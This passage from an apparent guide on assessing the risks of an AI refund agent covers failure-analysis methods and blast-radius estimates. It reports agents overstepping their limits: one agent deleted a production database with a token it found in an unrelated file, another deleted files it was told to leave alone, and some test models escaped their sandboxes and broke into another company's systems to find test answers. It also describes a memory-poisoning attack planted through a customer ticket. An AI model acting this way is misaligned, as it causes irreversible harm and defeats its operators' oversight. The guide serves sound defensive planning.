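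Between the two sessions, the engineer tests the forbidden rows by using the agent's credentials to send requests directly to a test copy of the systems, without involving the language model. These requests include changing bank details, deleting an order and refunding money to another account. If any request succeeds, only the agent's instructions were preventing that action, and the engineer has to add a block that doesn't depend on them before the pilot.

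## How the group finds what could go wrong

In the second session, the group has 35 minutes to work out how the actions on its sorted list could fail. Psychologists, safety engineers and security specialists have developed methods for this, most of them long before AI agents existed. Five of these methods are worth knowing, and the group can use the useful part of each without carrying out any in full.

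### Imagining that the project has failed

The quickest method is the pre-mortem, which Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Once the group knows the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

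At the shop, the facilitator might announce that six months have passed and the company has switched off the refund agent for good. The front-line worker might write that customers learned to claim damage on anything under $100. The process owner might write that staff spent longer correcting emails than they used to spend on refunds. Klein has the project manager read first, but the shop should start with the front-line worker, who may not want to contradict a boss who has already spoken.

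### Taking the work apart step by step

The US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and aerospace companies, car makers and hospitals later adopted the method. The group starts from a map of the process and lists the ways each step could fail, with their causes and effects. It scores every failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and plans remedies for the failures with the highest products. The group records the results in a table with one row per failure. At the step "Read the order", for example, the agent might open the wrong order because the customer mistyped the number.

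A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the group more help thinking of failures. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s to examine chemical plant designs. The group states exactly what one part of the system should do, then combines that intention with each of a fixed set of guide words. For a pipe, "no" and "more" give the deviations "no flow" and "more flow". The group then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and checks which safeguards already exist.

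For the step "issue refund", the intention could be to pay the customer the amount due under the policy, once, to the original payment method, after the warehouse has scanned any item the customer has to return. Five guide words then give these deviations:

| Guide word | What happens | Possible cause | Do the agreed limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A customer who is owed money gets nothing | The agent takes a crack in a photo for a shadow | No |
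| More | The customer gets too much | One item came back, but the agent refunds the whole order | Only above $100, where a person has to agree |
| Other than | A stranger gets the money | A customer reporting damage mistyped the order number | No, because the stranger's card is the original payment method for that order |
| Too early | The money leaves before the goods return | The agent accepts a courier's receipt as proof | Yes, if the payment system checks for the warehouse scan |
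| Repeated | The customer gets the same refund twice | The payment system responds slowly, so the agent tries again | Only in part |

The last row exposes a gap in the rules from the first session. The payment system rejects a second full refund, and it requires approval once refunds on an order total more than $100. But if a customer returns a $40 item from a $120 order, the agent can refund the $40 twice without breaking either rule. The engineer can fix this by having the payment system accept only one refund per returned item.

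### Looking at who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began developing it in 2004. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as a replacement for traditional methods such as HAZOP in complex systems.

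The group first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram showing what each controller commands and what information it gets back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a controller may be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. The group asks how each command could become unsafe. Finally, it works out why that might happen and writes a constraint to prevent it.

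The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, for agents. They argue that the risks of agents often emerge from interactions between models, people, tools and data, so examining each component separately is not enough. They make this recommendation briefly, in a closing section on future risks, and give no worked example.

STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. For "issue refund", they could lead the group to these cases:

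| Kind of unsafe control action | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | The agent prepares a $150 refund, and the employee assumes that the agent will also release it |
| Someone gives the command when it is unsafe | An employee has already sent a replacement, so the customer gets both the item and the money |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent emails the customer that the refund is complete, then issues it, and the payment fails |
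| The command stops too soon or continues too long | During a recall, buyers of a faulty lamp get refunds without returning it, and the agent keeps applying this exception after the recall ends |

The group could easily miss the replacement if it used only the five guide words above. The refund is for the right amount, goes to the right card, and is sent once and on time, so nothing deviates from the intention. The group finds the problem when someone draws the diagram and notices that employees can also settle a complaint, in a system the agent cannot see. The constraint would be that the payment system blocks a refund if the order already has a replacement. An experienced HAZOP leader might have found the problem using another standard guide word, "as well as".

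Guide words work better than the four kinds of unsafe control action for finding errors of size and number. An oversized or duplicate refund does count as a command given when it is unsafe, but that phrase doesn't mention amounts or repeats, so a group that used only the four kinds could well overlook a $40 refund that goes out twice.

### Thinking like an attacker

In threat modelling, the group assumes that somebody wants to make the system fail or use it for their own ends. The group starts with a diagram of the system and works out what an attacker would want, where they could get in, and what would stop them. A popular aid is STRIDE, a list of six threats that Microsoft engineers drew up in 1999: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

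OpenAI recommends keeping established lists like STRIDE but treating the agent as an actor within the company, not just another piece of software. The group traces each path from text an outsider can influence to a harmful effect, then identifies the independent boundary that limits that effect. The previous section covered these boundaries for prompt injection.

OpenAI also lists eight classes of attack and failure to test. The shop might overlook one of them, memory poisoning, in which harmful text continues to influence the agent in later tasks. The refund agent may add internal notes to orders. A customer could write a ticket that leads it to note "supervisor has verified this customer's claims", then open another ticket about the same order a month later. The agent would find the note in the shop's own records and might trust it more than anything a customer wrote. The shop could prevent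 this by marking which notes the agent wrote and hiding them from later runs.

OpenAI suggests modelling separate components first, such as credentials and tools, because this is easier than modelling a broad system. This partly conflicts with the agencies' warning about component-level analysis, although OpenAI does intend the pieces to be combined afterwards. The shop has only one agent and four tools, so it can draw everything on one sheet instead of modelling the components separately.

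Threat modelling is a poor way to find honest mistakes. A security specialist looking for attackers has no particular reason to think of a customer who mistypes an order number.

### How much such sessions find

In 2009, two groups of staff from different professions at two English hospitals carried out separate FMEAs of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups described the process in the same five main steps, and each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. The groups also scored the failures very differently, so they set different priorities.

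The two groups each found 50 failures, 17 of which were found by both, so together they found 83 different failures. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. The same calculation here gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures, which would mean each group found about a third of the total. The calculation assumes that every failure was equally easy to find. Since some are more obvious than others, the true total was probably higher.

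In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the two groups' findings with the hospitals' incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither group had included. The sample is small and hospital staff do not report every incident, but the result should worry the shop, where the equivalent of an omitted dose is a refund that never arrives. The guide word "no" and STPA's missing command can both help a group find such omissions. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own knowledge and experience, and an obvious one for the shop is its customer complaints.

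*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), by Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, describes a trial of FMEA in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Teams of three to six people, including a facilitator, analysed eight processes, taking two to four hours on each. They found 59 failures and planned 52 remedies. Staff had proposed another 11 topics, but participants had no time to analyse seven of them. Färlin-Helin and colleagues consider the method suitable. They also point out that studies of FMEA seldom report whether failures fell afterwards.

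Research on pre-mortems has more encouraging results on how many ideas people produce than on what they do with them. Klein says a 1989 experiment found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a chapter in an online text on decision-making, corrects this claim, explaining that participants gave about 30% more reasons but the researchers did not assess their quality.

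A later experiment, in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared the quality of the risks that teams found through pre-mortems and through ordinary brainstorming. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Expert judges, who scored the results independently, found that the pre-mortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario was based on a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting risks that its planners had missed. This is probably the best evidence for using a pre-mortem in a workshop, because the participants and the task resemble real ones.

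Other experiments measured confidence. *The premortem* describes one in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu lockdown. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In an experiment with 53 students, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a larger drop among those who did a pre-mortem than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A separate experiment with 43 participants found no significant difference in confidence between groups and individuals, so participants could reasonably do part of the exercise alone before the meeting.

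Lowering people's confidence in a plan is useful only if they then change it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main reasons, yet few teams simplified their game. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports on three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Gandhi's participants worked alone on personal goals, so a team planning a refund agent may behave differently. Even so, the facilitator should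 ask everyone for at least one reason for failure that begins with "we".

The main comparison of STPA with other methods is a classroom experiment, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). In it, 21 students used STPA, FMEA and fault trees (which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it) to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, though a longer list does not necessarily contain the most important ones. STPA also took more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. The students had little or no experience of safety analysis, which makes them a fair stand-in for a company's first workshop.

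### STPA on AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive enforceable rules from a list of losses. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes by moving meetings and emailing the people involved. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the agent only lists events, changes them and sends emails, all of which it should be able to do.

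Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. They ask what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak for the user, who values privacy, or a late notice for other attendees, who value prompt news. From these losses they derive two precise rules. An email must exclude anything private to people other than its recipient, and every change must lead directly to one email per attendee. The shop could easily start the same way. Its list of people affected would include customers who are owed money, which would make wrongly refused refunds hard to overlook.

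The researchers checked their rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that software searches for violations. The software quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent, so the result shows that the rules are consistent but not that the analysis found every important hazard.

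*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is relevant if the shop asks a language model to list failures. It applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis and identifies hazards such as a model request that nobody logs, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. A group can still use a language model to suggest failures, but it should keep the prompt and model version with the results, and a person should check each suggestion against the real workflow.

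### Scoring the failures

Many groups score the failures they list, because a list of forty is too long to discuss in a short session. The most common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adds a score for how hard the failure is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000 if each score is from 1 to 10.

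Shebl and colleagues explain what is wrong with multiplying the severity, likelihood and detection scores. The scores are ranks, and an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. It can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and very different failures can share one. For example, severity 3, likelihood 8 and detection 8 give 192, as do severity 8, likelihood 3 and detection 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the milder failure's product but only 24 to the more severe one's.

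*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* shows this effect in an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Unnecessary coaching of a patient's breathing scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Overriding a failed dose check, with a severity of 9, ranked lower because it scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360. Sorting by severity first would reverse the order.

A risk matrix has similar faults. Suppose the shop assigns likelihood level 3 to events that happen 10 to 100 times a year, and level 4 to those that happen 100 to 1,000 times. Severity level 2 means a loss of $10 to $100, and level 3 means $100 to $1,000. A wrong refund of $120 once a month scores 3 × 3 = 9 and costs $1,440 a year. Overpayments of $90 that happen 900 times a year score 4 × 2 = 8 and cost $81,000. The matrix ranks the overpayments lower even though they cost 56 times as much. It also hides differences within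 a cell, since a $950 loss that happens 95 times a year would also score 9 but cost about $90,000.

People also disagree about the scores. At the radiotherapy centre, team members scored 34 failures separately before they met. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, likelihood or detectability differed by more than five points. The team discussed these cases in detail before agreeing on final scores. The Finnish teams scored only by consensus, so their results don't show whether members disagreed. If a group uses scores, members should write them down privately first, because a wide gap may mean that one person knows something the others don't.

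Defenders of these methods say the scores serve mainly to start a conversation. That is fair, and a short list may hardly need ranking. The Finnish teams, for example, planned a remedy for almost every failure they found. Defenders also point out that nobody has exact probabilities for a new system, but a group that can choose between "likely" and "very likely" can usually give a range. The front-line worker might say that the shop now overpays one to five customers a day, by $20 to $90 each. Everyone will understand those figures the same way, and the shop can later check them against its records. For harms without a price, such as a leaked address, the group can sort failures by severity and use likelihood only to order those that are equally bad.

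### AURA

In October 2025, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, proposed software that scores an agent's actions automatically. AURA can assess an agent before a company deploys it, or assess each action while the agent is running. A language model identifies the relevant circumstances of an action, such as an untrusted website, and rates its risk from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. The software then takes a weighted average:

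score = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its risk) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Each dimension's risk is itself a weighted average over the circumstances that apply to it. In the sample settings, the software automatically approves an action that scores below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and passes it to a person above 60.

Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose the refund agent is about to email one customer's address to another customer. If privacy scores 1.0 and nine other dimensions of equal weight score 0.1 each, the overall score is 19, and the sample settings would approve the email. Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and they advise reviewing the outliers when a low average hides a high score. A company can also add fixed rules that override the average, and such a rule would be essential here.

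AURA also stores its scores and reuses them when the same action comes up again. This saves time and money, but one mistaken low score could let many similar actions through until somebody corrects it. People can inspect and edit the stored scores, and the software prompts them for input when it detects uncertainty.

There is very little evidence of how well AURA works. The paper illustrates it with an agent that fills in sign-up forms on websites. One submission scores 58, so the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and carries out an identity check. The paper says that AURA reduces unintended registrations and data leaks but gives no counts, and its main text doesn't compare the scores with expert judgements or actual harm. The shop could use AURA's dimensions as prompts for discussion but should not use the score to decide which refunds to issue.

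### Using the 35 minutes

A full FMEA would take longer than the workshop's two sessions together, so the shop has to combine parts of several methods. The plan below does this, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The group can apply the guide words before the second session, since this step needs little discussion. The front-line worker and the engineer apply them to "issue refund" and "decline a request", while the process owner and the security specialist do the same without seeing the other pair's answers. The facilitator merges the two lists and adds any type of failure that appears in last year's complaints but on neither list. If the pairs found mostly different failures, as the hospital groups did, the shop should assume that many are still missing and rely more on limits that work regardless of what goes wrong.

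In the session, the group spends ten minutes on a pre-mortem and ten on a diagram of everyone and everything that can change an order, looking for decisions that depend on facts the agent can't see. It spends another ten minutes on attacks, starting from the text of a ticket. If ideas run out, the facilitator can read out a recorded failure of another company's agent. In the last five minutes, the group chooses the failures whose possible size it will estimate next, putting the most severe first even if they seem unlikely.

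## Blast radius and how to estimate it

The group now has 20 minutes to estimate the agent's blast radius for each serious failure on its short list, meaning how large the failure could grow before somebody stops the agent. Cloud engineers borrowed the term from explosives to describe everything that a single fault can damage. They limit the damage by dividing systems into parts that fail separately and by storing backups elsewhere, because a fault that destroys the original tends to destroy any copy kept beside it.

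### What an agent can reach and what it can complete

OpenAI defines an agent's blast radius as the harm it could still cause after enforced limits are taken into account. It distinguishes this from two measures that are easily confused with it. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read, do or contact with the access it has. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent could cause before another independent decision is made.

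Suppose the shop's largest orders are worth $500. With an ordinary staff account, the agent could refund any of them in full, so its reachable surface would include $500 refunds. Under the permissions from the first session, it can only prepare such a refund for a person to release. It can still read the order, but its blast radius no longer includes an unapproved $500 refund.

The maximum completed effect is the total of all the refunds the agent can complete before anyone makes a decision. This is easy to underestimate. If only refunds over $100 need a person's agreement, the group might put the figure at $100, but the agent can issue one $100 refund after another without anyone's agreement.

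Clinton suggests a quicker measure, scope times severity. Scope is how far the incident reaches, from one file to the whole organisation. Severity has four levels, which in rising order are an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure and a true incident. He gives no numbers for either, so they can't literally be multiplied, but the assessment takes a minute and needs no data.

Clinton's team estimated the blast radius of Anthropic's incident-response agent. The worst outcome they could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a chat channel that was already locked down. When the agent later asked another agent to write code, the worst outcome became a code change containing a production log line. The possible harm grew only slightly, because the agent could read little of value and a person had to review the code.

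The quick measure doesn't account for how fast an error repeats or how long it continues. One wrong refund is an annoyance to one customer. A failure that produces 1,200 wrong refunds gets the same rating unless somebody asks how often the error could happen.

### Estimating harm that repeats

Neither OpenAI nor Clinton gives a way to calculate the total. The sum below is a synthesis that needs only figures the engineer can measure or the group can reasonably guess.

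possible harm = actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops × worst harm per action

If a system enforces a cap on the total, the group uses the cap wherever it is lower.

Suppose the refund agent can issue 10 refunds a minute and keeps running for two hours after something goes wrong. The possible loss depends on which limits the payment system enforces:

| Limits in force | Calculation | Possible loss |
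|---|---|---|
| Only the value of the order (up to $500) | 10 × 120 × $500 | $600,000 |
| $100 per order | 10 × 120 × $100 | $120,000 |
| $100 per order and $3,000 an hour | 2 × $3,000 | $6,000 |

The last figure is half of what the shop would pay out on an ordinary day if it granted every request. The shop might decide it can absorb a loss of that size, but few small shops could absorb a loss of $600,000.

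The group should set the agent's speed in the estimate to the fastest rate the systems allow, because a failing agent isn't limited by how fast requests arrive. Over eight hours, the shop's 200 daily requests arrive about once every two and a half minutes, but the agent in the example works 25 times as fast. If the shop runs several copies of the agent, the engineer has to add their speeds and make sure the cap covers all of them.

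The time runs from the first wrong action to the last. It includes the time it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do, and have the stop take effect. The shop has no measurements yet, so it should try several values. Two hours is plausible if an employee checks the agent's refunds every two hours, but the time could be longer at night, when nobody may be checking.

For harm per action, the group uses the worst case rather than the average refund of $60. The result is an upper bound, and most failures would do far less harm. For example, at the normal pace, the agent would handle about 50 requests in two hours. If it overpaid one in ten by $20, the shop would lose $100.

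The $6,000 ceiling is useful even if the likely loss is $100. Nobody can estimate the likely loss with much confidence before the agent has handled real tickets, but the engineer can test the limits that determine the ceiling. The ceiling also lets the person who accepts the risk see the largest loss they are accepting.

The group should also ask whether the agent could reach enough orders to do that much damage. In two hours at full speed it could issue 1,200 refunds, which is six days' worth of requests. If its credentials open only the order behind each ticket, a day's 200 tickets could cost the shop at most $20,000, even without the hourly cap. Reaching 1,200 refunds would require a fault that lets the agent into old orders, or a customer with a script that submits a thousand tickets. Both are plausible, so the cap is worth having.

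### What a cap does and does not limit

With the hourly cap in place, the agent's speed hardly affects the total loss. At $1,000 a minute, it would reach the $3,000 cap in three minutes, and the payment system would reject its refunds for the rest of the hour. Raising the per-order limit to $500 would not change that total. The $100 limit still helps because it reduces what a dishonest customer can gain from one order.

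The blast radius can also depend on when the cap resets. Suppose the payment system resets it at the start of each clock hour, and the failure begins at 10:57. The agent can pay out $3,000 by 11:00, another $3,000 by 11:03 and another $3,000 just after noon, for a total of $9,000 within two hours. A cap that applies to any 60-minute period prevents this.

The cap also resets every hour, so the shop could lose up to $189,000 in the 63 hours between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. A safer payment system would stop the agent's refunds at the cap until a person reopens them. The shop could then lose at most $3,000 however long nobody looked, which would also be the agent's maximum completed effect in money. This only works if, before reopening refunds, the person finds out why the agent reached the cap.

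A cap must also leave room for ordinary work. If the shop granted all 200 requests, it would pay an average of $1,500 an hour, half the cap. But an agent that starts the morning with a full queue could reach the cap in five minutes by issuing 50 genuine refunds of $60. The shop gains little from that speed, since at one refund a minute the agent would still get through a day's requests in under three and a half hours.

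Slowing the agent would also reduce the number of wrong emails it could send, which the money cap does not limit. The agent emails customers about its decisions, and at 10 a minute it could send 1,200 wrong emails in two hours, which nobody could recall. Most would contain false statements rather than other people's data, because software fills in the address and order details. Without that safeguard, 1,200 customers could each receive a stranger's name and address.

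The refund cap could even cause some of the wrong emails. At $100 each, only 60 refunds would go through in two hours. If the agent ignored the rejections, it could tell the other 1,140 customers their money was on its way. The shop can prevent this by having the email tool send a confirmation only after the payment system reports a completed refund. To limit other email mistakes, the shop needs a cap on the number of emails. A cap of one a minute would allow at most 120 wrong emails in two hours.

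The shop could also limit the harm by delaying emails and payments. If the email system held every message for 30 minutes, the shop could cancel the last 300 of the 1,200 when it stopped the agent, but the other 900 would already have gone. With a delay of more than two hours, the shop could cancel them all. Few customers waiting for a refund would mind a delay of a few hours, and the shop could hold the payments for just as long.

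### Harms that do not fit the sum

Multiplication works when each action does a similar amount of harm and the harm ends when the agent stops. Several of the most serious failures do not meet both conditions.

OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but that a company cannot always undo the disclosure of that data. A stranger who has received a customer's address still has it after the agent stops. The number of leaked addresses is also a poor measure of the harm, since most customers would be annoyed, but one who is hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. The group should ask how many people's data the agent can read at once, and how bad the worst single leak would be. An agent with a credential that opens one order can read one customer's data per ticket, while an agent with a search tool could read the data of everyone who has ever bought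 anything.

A legal commitment can cost far more than the payment that creates it. If OpenAI's invoice agent renewed a subscription at $50 a month for three years, the payment system would record $50, but the company would owe $1,800. For any action that could bind the company, the group should write down the whole obligation and how long it lasts. At the shop, a person sends every free-text email, so the agent cannot promise a customer free repairs for life. It can still confirm a refund that the shop does not owe, and the legal specialist should determine whether the shop could withdraw that confirmation.

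Errors can also spread to other systems. If the agent wrongly records a lamp as returned, the stock system may offer it for sale, and another customer may buy a lamp that is not in the warehouse. The accounts will be wrong as well. Stopping the agent does not correct these errors, so the group should estimate how many hours it would take to find and repair the records.

The agent may do further damage while trying to help. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing technology company, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes such a case, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo its own error. A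 refund agent might notice that it has overpaid a customer and try to recover the money by refusing that customer's next three requests.

The calculation works better for wrongly refused refunds, but customers bear the loss. If the agent refused every valid request for a day, it could withhold up to $12,000 from them. A cap on refunds would not limit this loss, and the shop's accounts would look healthy because it had kept the money. The group should therefore estimate customers' losses on a separate line.

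### The PocketOS database

We can use recorded failures to check whether an estimate of this kind would have helped. The best-documented one happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database.

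The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task, then deleted the volume with one command in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

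Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be lost too. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that repairing those records alone would take weeks.

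More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but it recovered the data soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that the data was back.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that it did, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. Both writers agree that the command deleted the volume immediately, even though the same deletion through Railway's website could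 be cancelled within 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the command.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the same command was immediate and permanent. When a company estimates its blast radius, it should assume only the recovery that its supplier has promised in writing, and preferably only what the company has also tested.

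The calculation for repeated actions would not have helped here, because a single command did all the harm. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was far too late. Clinton's scope times severity would have worked better, since the whole database is the top of the scope scale and a true incident is the top of the severity scale, but only if someone had known what the token could do. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known. This is why the engineer at the shop tests the agent's actual credentials between the two sessions.

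The group should therefore look for the worst single action before multiplying anything. For example, the shop's payment system might have a command that refunds a whole batch of orders after a product recall, and using it once could cost more than two hours of ordinary mistakes would.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The second case has weaker evidence. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so readers can no longer check the first-hand account.

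According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was working on software that analyses historical stock-option data, and had told the agent to make its corrections in a copy and leave the original files alone. The first ten tasks went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the original files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that it used a clean-up script it had written itself. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

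The project used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but the deletion destroyed those versions too. A list of file names survived, but not the files' contents. It is unclear whether the developer ever recovered the files.

The agent deleted the original files at about 470 a second. To save half of them, somebody would have had to notice and stop it within 52 seconds. The sum works here, but it shows that a quicker response would have achieved little. Only a narrower reach or a backup on another machine could have limited the loss. The developer believed the agent was confined to a copy, but the pointers let it reach the originals. The shop could make the same mistake with its test system if test refunds go to the real payment provider.

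Agents can also find ways around their limits. TechTarget lists several incidents from July and August 2026 in which models left the closed environments where AI companies were testing them. Two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' live systems, and one of the cases went undetected for months. OpenAI's models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, and a refund agent without a command line has far fewer ways to escape. But if an agent has a command line, running it in a sandbox does not justify lowering the estimate by much.

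### The television season that no agent deleted

In October 2026, news outlets around the world reported that an AI agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a reality competition on TV4. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* was one of many such reports.

The story came from unnamed sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised their account on 14 October, saying that the production company had given an agent access to the server and the agent had irrecoverably destroyed hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) treated the claim as disputed.

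TV4 then investigated and found that the deletion was a human error and involved no AI, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. C21Media also reported TV4's denial in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*. A backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. The premiere moved from November to 2027.

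TV4 investigated its own programme, and no outsider has published a check of the result. But a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case does not belong on a list of agent failures, and it provides no data on an agent's access or speed. It does illustrate the value of keeping a copy that the failure cannot reach. TV4 could delay the season instead of losing it because it still had the raw footage. Railway's off-site backups gave PocketOS the same kind of protection.

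### What 188 cases can tell the group

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Individual stories may be flukes, but a collection this large supports using the workshop to look for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

The collection cannot show how often agents fail, because companies do not publish how many agents they run or how many tasks those agents complete without trouble. If the 188 cases came from 10,000 company agents, almost 2% of the agents would have caused damage, but if they came from a million, only about 0.02% would have.

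The number of failures is uncertain too. People who collect cases can include only the failures they hear about, and most companies have good reason to keep theirs quiet. A deleted database is also more likely to be reported than a refund that was $12 too high. The proportions in such a collection are therefore no more reliable than the total. Even if most of the cases involved deletion, deletion might not be the most common failure. Reports can also be wrong, and a list updated in mid-October could easily have included the one about the Swedish television season.

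Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about agents. That is a reason to check its cases against the affected companies' own statements before relying on them, though it doesn't make the cases false.

To test the shop's estimate, the facilitator can pick a recorded case and ask the engineer what would happen if the refund agent did the equivalent. In the PocketOS case, the equivalent would be the agent finding a forgotten token with full access to the payment system. If such a token exists anywhere the agent can read, the $100 limit and the hourly cap may not apply to it, and the estimate goes back up from $6,000 to $600,000 or more.

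## Which actions a person reviews, and how well review works

The limits on the refund agent cap the damage it can do in a day, but they don't separate fair refunds from unfair ones. If a customer sends a photo of a stained rug, nothing in the payment system shows whether the rug arrived that way. The group therefore has to decide which of the agent's decisions a person will check, and realistically estimate how many mistakes that person will catch.

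### From approving every step to checking afterwards

IMDA describes four forms of human involvement. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Form | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | An employee agrees to each refund, email and note |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | An employee agrees to each refund and sometimes finishes the ticket |
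| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | An employee agrees to refunds over $100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work later | An employee checks twenty of yesterday's refunds |

One agent can work under several of these forms at once. Under the permissions from the first session, an employee approves large refunds and free-text emails, while the agent issues small refunds alone. Somebody should still check a sample of the small refunds so the shop learns how often the agent gets them wrong. This check usually comes too late to stop a payment, unless the shop holds refunds for a few hours.

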